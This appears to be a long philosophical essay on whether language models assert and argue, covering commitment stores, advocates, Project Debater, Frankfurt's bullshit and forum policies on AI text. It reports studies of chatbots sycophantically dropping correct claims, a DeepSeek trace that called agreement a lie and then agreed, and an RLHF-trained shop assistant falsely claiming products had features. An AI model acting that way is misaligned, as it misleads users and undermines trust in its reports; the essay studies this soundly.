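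Almotahari nonetheless argues that current language models can't assert in the way that people do. People typically pass on knowledge by cooperating, and a cooperative speaker has what he calls "discursive respect": she is disposed to give proper weight to her listener's goal when she decides what to say, and to act accordingly. In a joint undertaking, people who show this respect are owed it in return. If you take care to get things right for me and I take none for you, I am free riding. But we don't owe such respect to current language models, so he concludes that they don't have it for us. Nor can they have a "quasi-respect" that plays the same role, because that would also give them a claim on us.

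The argument depends on what respect involves. If respect is only a disposition to take users' goals into account, post-training may have given models something close to it, though we could then say that this disposition creates no debt when the system has nothing at stake. If respect also requires caring about the listener, the argument looks sound, but it then excludes models because of that requirement. This brings Almotahari close to Butlin and Viebahn. Piwek (2024), in *Are conversational large language models speakers?*, likewise holds that a speaker must care how others assess her contributions. These writers start from different theories of language, but all find that models lack the caring they require.

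### Keeping score in a conversation

We can keep track of what a chatbot has said without deciding whether it means what it says. In *Fallacies* (1970), the philosopher Charles Hamblin described a "commitment store", a running list of the statements that each participant in a dialogue has made or accepted and not withdrawn. Saying something commits you to it whether or not you believe it, so anyone can fill in the store from a transcript.

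Suppose a user asks who would gain and who would lose from the congestion charge. The table shows the model's store as the conversation develops.

| What happens | What is in the model's store afterwards |
|---|---|
| The model claims that most low-paid workers in the centre would be worse off ($p$) | $p$ |
| The user asks why | $p$, which the model must now defend or withdraw |
| The model answers that a flat fee takes a bigger share of a low wage ($q$) and that most low-paid workers in the centre drive to work ($r$) | $p$, $q$, $r$, and the claim that $q$ and $r$ together support $p$ |
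| Later, on the subject of buses, the model writes that most low-paid workers in the centre come by bus ($s$) | All of these and $s$, although $r$ and $s$ cannot both be true |
| The user points this out, and the model withdraws $r$ | $p$, $q$, $s$, and the claim that $q$ and $r$ together support $p$ |

Both statements stay in the store after the contradiction, but the user is entitled to ask which one the model stands by. If the model withdraws $r$, it is consistent again, but $p$ lacks adequate support, because a fee on drivers may not hurt people who come by bus. The user can then challenge $p$ again, and the model must give a new reason or make a weaker claim, for example that the charge would be hardest on low-paid *drivers*.

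The model doesn't keep such a list. It generates each reply from the transcript, which contains the statements but doesn't mark which ones still stand. The store describes what the user may hold the model to, so the model can have one without keeping a record of it, just as a person can have one after forgetting what they said.

A withdrawal is meaningful only if the model makes it in response to a reason. In July 2024 Piwek asked two chatbots to multiply large numbers and then challenged their results. Gemini always conceded that he was right, even when he clearly wasn't, while ChatGPT-4o offered to recompute after every challenge. Both systems are old, but Tang and colleagues found in 2026 that newer models also abandon correct claims under repeated disagreement. The store would look the same after a reasoned withdrawal as after a sycophantic one. To tell them apart, the user could object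 to $q$, a claim of simple arithmetic, without giving a reason. If the model withdrew even that claim, she would have no grounds for relying on anything else in the store.

She needn't demand that the model always be right. In *The truth about assertion and retraction*, Kneer and Marsili review experiments which suggest that people don't expect speakers to make only true assertions. On that evidence, a speaker who got $r$ wrong hasn't necessarily broken a rule. Her response when someone shows her the mistake matters more.

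### Who answers when the conversation ends?

The next day, the user opens a new conversation. Unless the product carries over a memory of the old one, the model has no record of $p$ and may well write the opposite. A councillor who said $p$ on Monday is still committed to it on Tuesday, even if she has forgotten, because anyone can show her the minutes and ask her to defend or withdraw it. The user can keep a transcript, but she also needs someone who can answer for having written $p$.

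She could treat the model as the speaker and keep one store for everything it writes. That store would become inconsistent almost immediately. Even without essays written on request, it could contain contradictions, because the previous section's experiments show that a model's answers to the same question can differ with the language or the task. On Chalmers's view, the speaker is tied to a single conversation thread. Its store could stay consistent, but no speaker remains to answer for it after the thread ends. The Assistant character does appear in every conversation, but a character can't answer for contradictions in the text, just as Sherlock Holmes can't correct one in his stories.

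Congdon thinks Chalmers's search for the physical location of the thing we talk to reaches a dead end. If a model wrongly tells a user that she is exempt, she has a more practical version of the question, which is where to send her complaint.

The company is the obvious party to hold responsible for a false output, and it can retrain the model, correct the error publicly or pay compensation. But a company can be liable for a false statement without having made it. A manufacturer may have to pay for the damage caused by a faulty brake, even though it didn't use the brake to assert anything. Unless the company has endorsed the model's outputs, as the city did with its chatbot, it can accept liability without committing itself to defending $p$.

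If the user copies $p$ into a letter to the council and signs it, she commits herself to $p$. Daily Nous' *Editor of Ethics Floats AI-Use Guidelines* reports the personal opinion of an academic journal's editor, who says that an AI tool can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for what it produces. He says human authors must answer for the assertions and arguments in a submission, not merely for having used the tool. This addresses who is responsible for what the user publishes, but not who is responsible for what she read in the chat and believed.

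Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that this leaves an unusual kind of responsibility gap. When a self-driving car kills someone, we ask who is to blame for the harm. An assertion, though, creates an obligation to a particular person. If a neighbour tells you that your bank opens on Sundays, she owes you in particular the truth and a good reason for her claim. If a chatbot tells you the same thing, no one seems to owe you that. Löhr thinks we can't make sense of such conversations without attributing commitments to the chatbot. Either chatbots don't really speak, and we have no words for what they do, or we must broaden our notion of responsibility to cover them, which is the option he prefers.

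It isn't clear what holding a chatbot responsible in this broader sense would achieve. In Löhr's examples, a user complains that a film didn't start at eight, and the assistant apologises and promises to be more careful in future. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *beyond bullshit*, argue that chatbots can't make a morally serious apology, because they lack the linguistic agency to perform one and the moral agency that would make it matter. The promise may also not carry over to the next conversation. Within a conversation, a chatbot can still help the user by withdrawing the false claim, so that she stops relying on it. Someone else has to make amends or ensure that the mistake doesn't happen again.

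### What arguing adds to asserting

When the model defended $p$ in the table, it stated $q$ and $r$ and offered them as reasons for $p$. Someone who argues this way is committed to $q$ and $r$ supporting $p$. If she withdraws $r$, she has lost part of her case for $p$ and should notice, whereas someone who had only asserted the three separately could keep $p$ and $q$, which are still consistent. A simple test of a model is therefore whether it revisits $p$ after withdrawing $r$, without the user having to ask.

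Van Eemeren and Grootendorst's felicity conditions for arguing, listed earlier, cover more than this connection. Their content condition requires a group of assertions that express propositions. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, a model can't meet this condition, and the propositions exist only in the reader's interpretation. If Williams and Bayne are right, the model's defence of $p$ meets it in part. The congestion essays meet it less well, because the user asked for a case rather than the model's opinion.

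The essential condition requires an attempt to justify the standpoint to the listener. The defence of $p$ plausibly meets it, because the user asked why, and in a conversation an answer to that question normally counts as a justification. An essay written on request need not be an attempt to justify the charge to the user. The model's training favours essays that satisfy her, but she can be satisfied with an essay while rejecting its conclusion.

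A text's style doesn't establish that its writer was trying to convince anyone. In *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) had three older models reply to posts on a forum where people invite others to change their minds. Nearly all the replies contained expressions of trust, such as the one in the paper's title, which were rare in the human comments that had succeeded. In 83 per cent of comparisons, crowdworkers judged the model's reply more likely than the successful human comment to change the poster's view. The replies therefore looked like attempts to convince. But each prompt had told the model that it had one chance to change the poster's view, and the classifiers detected trust from the text alone.

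*On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) sets a higher standard for taking part in such exchanges, based on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's theory of communicative action. It holds that chatbots aren't proper communicative agents, because they adapt to what users write rather than reflecting on norms and redirecting their own conduct. To meet that standard, a model that withdraws $r$ because the user pointed out a contradiction would also have to recognise the contradiction as a reason to change what it does.

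The preparatory conditions concern the speaker's beliefs about the listener, such as the belief that there is still someone to convince. The user's "why?" is good evidence that she doesn't yet accept $p$, and a model can respond to it even if its mentalizing is crude. Sycophancy shows that models are sensitive to what users think, but they often respond in the wrong way. If a person supports the congestion charge and realises that her listener hates it, she has someone to convince, but a sycophantic model in the same position stops supporting the charge.

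The sincerity conditions require the speaker to believe her own argument. Using the patterns that Marks and Tegmark found, researchers could at least check whether a model represents a premise $q$ as true when it uses $q$ to defend $p$. It is less obvious how to do this for a claim like "the city should not introduce a congestion charge", which depends on values as well as facts.

An insincere arguer may still be arguing, but only something capable of belief can be insincere. A thermometer that gives a wrong reading, for example, isn't lying. In the conversation about traffic lights described earlier, DeepSeek wrote in its reasoning trace that agreeing with the user would be a lie, and then agreed. If the trace accurately reflected what the model represented as true, the reply was insincere, or something close to it. But the trace may have been only more text in the style of a conscientious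 assistant, in which case the sincerity conditions didn't apply to the reply.

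## How does a model differ from an advocate who can argue either side?

Many people argue without meeting the sincerity conditions. A barrister may argue for a client she thinks is in the wrong. Competitive debaters often learn which side they are on a few minutes before they speak. The Catholic Church used to appoint an official, known as the devil's advocate, to argue against declaring someone a saint. A committee may still ask one of its members to attack a plan that everybody likes. A ghostwriter can draft a councillor's column in favour of a congestion charge that the ghostwriter opposes.

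We say that barristers, debaters and devil's advocates argue, and that a ghostwritten column contains an argument. Anyone who thinks a model can't argue because it has no point of view must either stop saying this or identify something else that advocates have and the model lacks. We can't dismiss advocacy as pretence, because judges decide real cases partly on what barristers say, and a barrister can lose a case because of a flaw in her argument.

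### Premises that nobody asserts

Mathematicians even argue from premises that they are trying to refute. This proof shows that there is no smallest positive fraction:

- Suppose that there is a smallest positive fraction, and call it $r$.
- Half of $r$ is also a positive fraction, and it is smaller than $r$.
- So $r$ is not the smallest positive fraction, which contradicts the supposition.
- So there is no smallest positive fraction.

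Logicians write the rule behind the last step as

$$\frac{\Gamma,\,A\vdash\bot}{\Gamma\vdash\neg A}$$

Here $A$ is the supposition, $\Gamma$ is everything else the proof relies on, $\bot$ is a contradiction and $\neg A$ means that $A$ is false. The sign $\vdash$ means that what is on its right follows from what is on its left. $A$ is one of the premises above the line but not below it, where the only premises left are the ordinary facts about fractions.

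The mathematician never believed the first line, but she does assert the conclusion. So the proof shows that an arguer can use a premise she rejects, but not that she can argue without asserting anything. Other arguments come closer to asserting nothing. A transport planner might say, "Suppose the charge cuts traffic by a fifth. Buses would then move faster, so each could make more trips a day." She asserts neither that traffic will fall nor that buses will make more trips. At most she is committed to the claim that the first would make the second possible, which a critic could attack by pointing out that the drivers' shifts are already full.

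We could read each congestion essay this way, as what someone could say to defend that side. Anthropic's instruction to present such an essay as the case its defenders would make fits this reading. But the essays' premises are presented as fact. If "Many rush-hour drivers work fixed shifts and live where no bus runs" is false, the argument that relies on it fails. The model still has to get the facts about the buses right, though the user's request may excuse it from believing the conclusion.

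### What else does an advocate have?

Human advocates differ from each other in several ways that might matter.

| | Who holds the standpoint? | What standards bind the advocate? | Who answers objections? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrister | Usually the client | Duties to the court and the client | The barrister |
| Competitive debater | Perhaps nobody | The rules of the competition | The debater |
| Devil's advocate on a committee | Perhaps nobody | Whatever the committee expects | The devil's advocate |
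| Ghostwriter | Usually the person who signs | A contract | The person who signs |

A barrister who takes on a dispute over a strip of land between two gardens has probably never had an opinion about who owns it, and she may argue the whole case without forming one. This is a problem for a common reply to the objection, that an advocate has views of her own and sets them aside for the job, because the barrister had no view to set aside. Defenders of the reply could instead claim only that an advocate must be able to hold views about something. A model might meet that weaker requirement, since models in the experiments on consistency gave steady answers to some questions, though not to others.

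Another reply is that the advocate's role carries duties and penalties. In England a barrister's duty to the court comes before her duty to her client. She must not knowingly mislead the judge, she must mention legal authorities that count against her, and she can lose her right to practise. A model has nothing quite like this. Its developers write rules for it and train it to follow them, but on Butlin and Viebahn's view nothing that happens to a model as a result is bad *for* it. Flenady and Sparrow (2025) argue in *Cut the Bullshit* that generative AI systems are epistemically irresponsible by their very constitution. A barrister can't make her client responsible for the accuracy of what she tells the court, but Flenady and Sparrow discuss the suggestion that students should take responsibility for the accuracy of whatever such a system contributes to their learning.

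A barrister has professional duties that a model lacks, and they give a judge a reason to rely on what the barrister says. But these duties don't explain what makes advocacy a form of arguing, because an impostor who poses as a barrister in court has none of them and still argues the case.

Perhaps advocates can argue without a point of view of their own because a client supplies one. The user may do the same for a model. If she supports the charge and wants help making her case, the model is much like the ghostwriter, although the difficulties with assertion by proxy remain. But the user in the running example asked for both essays and can't hold both standpoints. Human advocates don't always have a client with a view either. Debating competitions often assign sides by chance, and courts sometimes appoint a lawyer to defend a ruling that neither party wants to defend.

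A better reply is that an advocate understands what would count against her case. An actor in a courtroom drama could deliver the same closing speech word for word. Neither has to believe in the defendant's innocence, but only the advocate is arguing for it. If evidence emerges that the train in the defendant's alibi doesn't run on Sundays, she has to repair the alibi or drop it, while the actor carries on with the script.

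Models have some of an advocate's skill. In de Wynter and Yuan's debates, GPT-4 Turbo had to respond to objections that its opponents chose, which it could not have done from a fixed script. But a sycophantic model drops correct claims under pressure, whereas a good barrister would not drop a sound alibi because the judge looked doubtful. She also works out her opponent's case beforehand and words her own to withstand it. A model can write the opposing case on request, but that doesn't show that it used those objections when it wrote its first essay.

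### A machine built to take sides

In 2012, IBM began work on Project Debater, a machine that does this kind of preparation. In February 2019, the system argued for subsidising preschool against Harish Natarajan, a champion debater, after each side had 15 minutes to prepare. According to Scientific American, Natarajan won the audience vote, though the system had won one debate in 2018 and almost tied another.

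The vote is weak evidence about who argued better. The winner was whoever won over more of the audience. Before the debate, 79 per cent favoured the subsidy and 13 per cent opposed it, so the machine could win over at most 21 per cent and Natarajan 87 per cent.

Slonim, Bilu and colleagues (2021), in *An autonomous debating system*, describe its four main parts:

- **Argument mining** searched about 400 million newspaper articles for sentences that made or supported claims about the motion. Neural networks ranked the sentences, and a classifier decided which side each one was on.
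- **A knowledge base** held arguments that people had written or edited for themes that recur across debates. For example, a debate about banning almost anything can use the argument that bans create black markets.
- **Rebuttal** began before the debate with a list of claims the opponent might make. The system then converted the opponent's speech to text, checked which of those claims had come up and chose responses.
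- **Debate construction** removed repetitions, grouped similar arguments under themes such as poverty and arranged them with a template.

Across 78 motions, mined sentences supplied 41.8 per cent of the content, the knowledge base 27.0 per cent and stock phrases 17.6 per cent.

In Project Debater, the side was an explicit setting, and an engineer could trace a sentence in a speech to the search that found it and the classifier that put it on the right side. A general language model has no separate parts for these jobs, so researchers need experiments like the ones on rhyme to find out how a request for one side shapes the text. Many of Project Debater's premises had also appeared in a newspaper, so a journalist or someone the journalist quoted had probably asserted them, whereas a language model writes most of its sentences from scratch.

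Slonim and colleagues thought it implausible that a single neural network could handle every part of debating. Within a few years, GPT-4 Turbo was debating people in writing, with a set of rules but no library of prepared arguments. At the time, though, Slonim and colleagues' approach worked better. Crowdworkers rated Project Debater's opening speeches well above those of a version of GPT-2 trained for the task, and close to those of human experts. They also rated, on a five-point scale, whether its performance in fuller debates was decent, and the average was 4 or more on 50 of the 78 motions. They read transcripts and scored only the machine's side, so these ratings don't show how it would do against a good opponent.

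One of its most common mistakes was putting an argument on the wrong side. It also used arguments about livestock in a debate about increasing the use of artificial insemination. When it opposed subsidies for athletes, it listed the ways sport harms their health and only partly addressed whether the subsidies were good policy. These sentences matched the topic and often the side, but failed to answer the question being debated.

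Project Debater thus had an aim, prepared for objections and answered some of them, but we need not suppose that it had an opinion about preschools. Reversing one setting would have made the same components search for arguments for the opposite side. The speech about livestock is a better reason to doubt that it argued than its lack of a view is.

### Bullshit in Frankfurt's sense

Neither a barrister nor Project Debater picks a conclusion because it is true. In *On Bullshit* (1986), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that a certain kind of indifference to truth is worse than lying. Liars have to pay attention to the truth in order to lead people away from it, but bullshitters don't care about it either way. Fisher (2024) sets out his account as four conditions:

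- The speaker doesn't care whether what she says is true.
- She doesn't care what her audience believes about it.
- She intends to deceive them into thinking that she isn't bullshitting.
- Bullshitting and lying are incompatible.

Her example is a politician who tells the residents of a town that its people make it wonderful. He does not know or care whether that is true or whether they believe it, as long as they think he is sincere. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes Frankfurt on the deception involved: "What he does necessarily attempt to deceive us about is his enterprise."

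By this standard an honest barrister isn't bullshitting, because everyone in court knows what she is doing. She may not care whether her client ought to win, but she has to care whether her premises are true, since her opponent will check them and she must not mislead the judge.

The Language Log post discusses a 2024 paper, also called *ChatGPT is bullshit*, by the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater. They distinguish hard bullshit, which is intended to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims, from soft bullshit, which is not. They are confident that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind. They argue that it is indifferent to truth whether or not it has intentions, since without them it can't intend to convey truths, and if it has them, its design suggests that it aims to sound convincing rather than to be accurate.

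The claim about design fits a base model better than a current assistant, which developers tune partly for accuracy.

Hicks and colleagues are more tentative about hard bullshit. They suggest that ChatGPT's function is to imitate human speech, and that this amounts to trying to pass as a speaker with beliefs and intentions. But Röttger and colleagues found that models often disclaim opinions on the ground that they are AIs. A model that does this is a poor example of a program trying to pass as a person with beliefs. Context also matters. Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT is not bullshit* mentions students who use ChatGPT as a debate partner. A student who has just told it which side to take knows that it is arguing that side on request.

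Fisher accepts the comparison with human bullshitters but thinks Frankfurt's definition needs more revision. Indifference may itself be a state of mind, which a mindless system would lack. And if a system has no intentions, it may not *say* anything. Wind in the trees can sound like "shhh" without telling anyone to be quiet. Because the wind says nothing, it can't be indifferent to the truth of what it says.

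She therefore proposes a definition that doesn't mention minds. A model engages in "mindless bullshitting" when it answers a request for facts with a claim it hasn't checked for truth. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT about the time John Major, a former British prime minister, fell into a pond. It produced a detailed story set in the summer of 1992. A month later she got the reply that there was no record of such an incident, though other users could still get false accounts. On her definition, a system stops bullshitting if it checks its answers or retrieves them from an outside source, even when the source is bad and the answer is false.

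An essay written on request only partly fits this definition. A user who asks for a case against the charge wants its premises about wages and buses to be accurate, but she isn't asking whether the charge is a good idea.

Retrieval is also an odd test to apply to advocates. Project Debater retrieved many of its sentences from newspapers, so by Fisher's standard those parts of its speeches would probably not be bullshit. But it chose them because they favoured its side, and an advocate who checks every sentence can still leave out everything that would change the listener's mind.

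### Measuring indifference

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, try to measure indifference by comparing what a model claims with what it seems to believe. For each statement they record $p$, the probability that the model gives to its being true when asked a multiple-choice question, and $y$, which is 1 if the model claims that the statement is true and 0 if it claims that it is false. Their Bullshit Index is

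$$\mathrm{BI}=1-|r|,\qquad r=\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

Here $\mu_1$ is the average belief in the statements the model labels true, $\mu_0$ is the average for those it labels false, $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of the beliefs, and $q$ is the share of statements it labels true.

Suppose a model believes four statements to degree 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it calls the first two true and the others false, $r$ is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it does the reverse, $r$ is −0.99 and the index is again 0.01, because a model that consistently lies isn't indifferent to the truth. If it calls only the 0.9 and 0.1 statements true, its average belief is 0.5 both in the statements it calls true and in those it calls false, so the index is 1.

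A debater whose side is always chosen by coin toss would, over a long career, score close to 1 on the index for her conclusions, since her claims about which policies are right would be unrelated to her beliefs. Few people would call her a bullshitter, because her audience knows about the toss. The index measures indifference but not the concealment that Frankfurt thought essential.

In the main experiment, an assistant in a simulated shop helped a customer who wanted a product with a certain feature but could see only the prices, so concealment would have mattered. The researchers varied what the assistant knew about the cheapest product. The table shows how often an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 claimed that this product had the feature, before and after RLHF aimed at satisfying the customer.

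| What the assistant knew | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The association between what the assistant knew and what it claimed fell from 0.575 to 0.269, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Liang and colleagues describe this as becoming largely indifferent to the truth. The indifference wasn't complete, since that would give the same figure in every row. They add that the assistant's estimated beliefs didn't get much worse, but it became less committed to reporting them.

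This result comes from one kind of training on small, old models, and training that rewarded accurate advice might have the opposite effect. But it does show that a model can learn to favour a side that the customer hasn't been told about, as when the shop assistant argues for the cheapest product while appearing to advise.

The study also counts kinds of bullshit, including empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words" and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. Asking models to reason step by step increased empty rhetoric and paltering. Weasel words were the most common kind in political answers. These counts are less reliable than the results from the shop because people who labelled the same responses barely agreed, scoring 0.03 to 0.18 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. However, the model that did the counting matched the majority in 70 to 90 per cent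 of cases.

Advocates are typically tempted to palter, which means to mislead people with true statements. Every premise in both congestion essays could be true, but each essay leaves out what the other includes. These omissions don't mislead anyone who asked for one side, but they could mislead a resident who was given one essay as impartial advice.

### Bad, insincere, or no argument at all?

A premise offered with indifference to the truth may still be true, as Frankfurt said of bullshit. Indifference does make claims less useful, but only to readers who can't check them. If half the products in the shop had the feature and half lacked it, the assistant's claim that a product had it would have been right 88 per cent of the time before the training and 59 per cent afterwards.

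Whether an indifferent argument is insincere depends partly on what the audience takes it to be. Barristers and debaters often don't believe the position they defend, but they don't present it as their own opinion. The user who asked for the congestion essays, like a judge listening to a barrister, understands that the argument may not be the writer's own view. The customer in the shop has no such understanding, so a human assistant who argued to her with the same indifference would be insincere. Calling a model insincere for doing this assumes that it can have beliefs to misreport.

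Indifference to truth does not seem to prevent someone from arguing. Frankfurt's politician isn't arguing when he praises the town, but that is because he gives no reasons. A debater who invents a figure for shop closures is still arguing, though dishonestly, and her opponent can attack the figure as a false premise. It would be more plausible to say that a debater wasn't arguing if she didn't care whether her statements had any bearing on the motion. She might talk fluently about shops, buses and wages without offering any of it as a reason.

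We can test whether a writer responds to evidence without asking about the writer's opinions. A ghostwriter who has never cared about road pricing would still cut the line about retail parks if she learned that they had all closed. If a model were given the same information halfway through the essay and kept the line, that would be a better reason to deny that it was arguing than its lack of a view on road pricing.

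## Does it matter to readers that nobody holds the view?

The essay against the congestion charge claims that shops would lose customers to retail parks. If the retail parks have closed, the claim is false, whoever or whatever wrote it. If they are open, a councillor who dismisses the essay because a chatbot wrote it still doesn't know whether the shops are at risk. Logicians use the term "genetic fallacy" for rejecting a claim merely because of its source. By that standard, the fact that nobody holds the essay's view gives a reader no evidence for or against introducing the charge.

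The accusation is fair against anyone who decides that an argument's conclusion is false because a model wrote it, but not against someone who just won't take the model's word for the bus routes. A reader can often judge for herself whether a premise supports a conclusion, but she may have to trust the writer that the premise is true. She can work out that a flat fee takes a bigger share of a low wage, but not where the night buses run. If nobody vouches for a claim about the routes, she has to look it up.

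### What readers want from a writer

*LLM-generated text is not testimony* extends this distrust well beyond facts about buses. Its author, who writes as TsviBT, begins by asking how a difference in two people's thinking could matter to readers, who see only the words, if both publish identical texts. TsviBT answers that the process behind a text determines how readers should interpret it and how they should respond to whoever published it.

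In one of the essay's examples, Carol says that Alice is a liar, Bob says that she is a cheat, and David concludes that people should shun her. If Carol and Bob both got their stories from Eve, David has only one witness. TsviBT complains that readers can't see such connections in text from a model, because it repeats claims without sources and so passes for a consensus. Suppose a council receives forty letters that all object to the charge on behalf of low-paid cleaners. The council learns more about the city if forty residents each noticed the problem themselves than if they all asked a chatbot, especially since Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies tend to give the same reasons.

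TsviBT also argues that there is never a good reason to post a model's text as one's own. People who haven't investigated its surprising claims don't know whether those claims are right, people who have investigated them could write something better themselves, and there is no reason to post text that contains nothing surprising. The claim about people who have investigated is the weak one, because someone can check a surprising result thoroughly and still write badly or have to write in a second language.

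Several commenters objected to the essay's premise that, as of 2025, there is no mind behind a model's text. One said that just interacting with models contradicts it. TsviBT replied that models may well have whatever mental states they need for grammar, or for facts such as Baghdad being the capital of Iraq. But TsviBT thinks they lack the deeper processes that generate concepts, which people need for new science.

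Another commenter pointed out that GPT-5 had written code and corrected itself while working on a scientific problem, although the essay says that no mind behind the text is carrying out investigations. TsviBT answered that "investigations" in the essay referred to those that end in new and interesting concepts. A critic said this gave an ordinary word a private meaning, but later retracted the comments because the two were failing to communicate. The critic seems right about the word, because a program that runs a test, finds an error and fixes it has investigated something, even if it has no interest in the subject once the task is over.

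The dispute about minds may not matter much for the essay's practical advice. One commenter observed that even if models have minds, the text a model writes for you is not *your* testimony. Another noted that nearly the same complaint applies to hiring a ghostwriter to expand a rough draft, which caused little trouble in the past because ghostwriters are expensive. On this reading, the name at the top of the text misleads the reader. A ghostwriter who passionately opposes the charge would mislead her just as much if the person who signed the column had no opinion.

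Many texts are written partly by a person and partly by a model. TsviBT concedes that the objection weakens the more a person changes a model's draft, provided that they would have changed anything they found wrong. TsviBT also suggests sharing the prompt instead of the model's text, but this works badly when the text comes from a long exchange because, as a commenter pointed out, readers often couldn't reproduce the result without the whole conversation.

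### LessWrong's rules

The essay appeared on LessWrong, a discussion forum whose members write a great deal about AI. In 2026 the forum's moderators drew on it for a new policy, which they announced in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. An earlier rule had told people who used AI for writing assistance to spend at least a minute on every 50 words, to include nothing they hadn't verified, and to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. The new rules depend on who wrote the sentences:

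| What the author did | Does it need a label? |
|---|---|
| Posted text that a model wrote, with or without human editing | Yes |
| Wrote the text, then had a model edit it substantially | Yes |
| Wrote the text, then had a model edit it lightly | No |
| Found facts or arguments with a model's help, then wrote them up in their own words | No |
| Posted computer code | No |

The label is a block within the post that names the model. Software estimates how likely it is that a model wrote the rest, and the site automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold.

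The announcement quotes the essay's summary but doesn't rely on the claim about minds. It says the norm makes sense if somebody else produced the text, because the poster then misinforms readers about what the poster believes. Suppose a reader asks why the poster is so confident that shops will close. The poster rereads the sentence, finds that the model wrote it, and realises they aren't confident at all.

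Under the policy's exemption for arguments, an author can take the whole case against the charge from a model without labeling it, as long as she puts it in her own words. The forum therefore lets anyone use a reason whatever its source, much as avoiding the genetic fallacy requires. It requires a label for the model's wording because readers take an author's sentences as reports of what she thinks.

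In the comments, a moderator said that posts on the forum should often mention experiences, such as having found something surprising. When a model writes such a phrase, editing usually can't make it true. Neel Nanda, an AI researcher, described dictating his drafts, having Gemini tidy them up and editing the result. He proposed that authors could instead declare that they stand by a text as much as if they had written it themselves. The moderator replied that people are surprisingly bad at judging whether they do. But the moderators didn't object to the posts Nanda had written with a model's help, partly because the posts scored zero on the detector and didn't sound like a model.

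A detector measures style, so it can't show whether an author holds the view in the post. It would pass an essay that someone wrote by hand for a position she doesn't believe, and it might reject one that a model polished for someone who believed it. The moderators offer to look at such cases before publication, which helps, but they have to take the author's word for what she believes.

In *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, the essayist Gwern gives a different reason for restricting such text. He argues that writing a comment should never take much less effort than reading it. Readers can paste a question into a chatbot themselves, so a person who posts the answer should have checked and improved it. This argument has little to do with belief, since Gwern would accept a carefully checked essay for a side its editor rejects but not a model's first draft posted by a sincere believer.

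### A checked proof and a piece of advice

How much the reader loses depends on how much she can check. One of the essay's commenters compared two imaginary posts. The first contains a two-thousand-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, which states that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. The second contains Vietnam veterans' first-person accounts of human rights abuses. If a model wrote both posts, the number is just as valuable, because anyone can verify it, but the accounts are worthless.

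A formally checked proof is like the number. Mathematicians can write proofs in a language that a program such as Lean is able to check, one step at a time. The earlier proof about fractions would establish this statement, where $r$ and $s$ are fractions:

$$\forall r>0\ \ \exists s\ \ (0<s<r)$$

If Lean accepts a proof that for every positive fraction there is a smaller positive one, the reader need not ask whether the writer believed, understood or cared about the result.

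She still has to read the statement. If the writer leaves out "$0<$", the statement is only that some fraction is smaller than $r$. Zero is smaller, so the proof takes one line and Lean accepts it, but it doesn't show that there is no smallest positive fraction. The mistake is easy to see here, but in advanced mathematics a statement may depend on hundreds of lines of definitions, and most readers would need a mathematician to tell them that it means what the title claims. They would then be relying on the mathematician's testimony instead of the model's. They might also want someone to explain why the theorem is true, since a long list of valid steps can leave that unclear.

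The congestion charge is at the other extreme. Suppose ten surveys have measured shops' trade after a city introduced a charge. A resident asks a chatbot for advice, and it accurately reports three surveys that found a fall. If charges do no harm, each survey is equally likely to show a rise or a fall. If they do harm, each has an 80 per cent chance of showing a fall. The table shows how much the three reports should affect the resident's opinion.

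| How the writer chose the surveys | Chance of reporting three falls if charges do no harm | Chance if they do harm | Effect on the odds that charges do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked three of the ten at random | 0.125 | 0.512 | Multiplied by 4.1 |
| Looked for three that showed a fall | 0.945 | 0.9999 | Multiplied by 1.06 |

The resident reads the same three true sentences however the writer chose the surveys. They are good evidence if the writer picked the surveys at random, but almost no evidence if the writer looked for ones that reported falls. So it is not a fallacy for her to ask how the text came about, because the answer changes what its premises support.

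She could judge a human adviser by past advice, or ask which surveys the adviser left out. A model may have chosen these three surveys because of its training or because she mentioned that she owns a shop, and its explanation of the choice may not be accurate. But she can ask the model for the surveys that showed a rise, or repeat the question without mentioning her shop. Few human advisers would put up with that for long. These checks can replace some of the trust she would have placed in a person.

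Checking is less useful when the advice depends on weighing values, such as whether faster buses for many people justify a cost that falls hardest on a few. If the model gives a reason for its answer, the resident can assess that reason as she would anybody's. However, people also read opinions to find out what others in the city care about and would accept. Readers learn something about one resident when a columnist says she would pay the charge for faster buses, but not when a model writes the same sentence.

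### How well do models persuade?

Many readers change their minds after talking to a model. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several models with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 listeners. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, had a text conversation, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell listeners whether they were talking to a person or a model. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

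The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten positions, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Shift in agreement, compared with the control group | The models' lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
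| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. It didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount. The last row compares the coached debaters only with the models in their own experiment. Measured the same way, the models led the uncoached debaters by 6.0 points.

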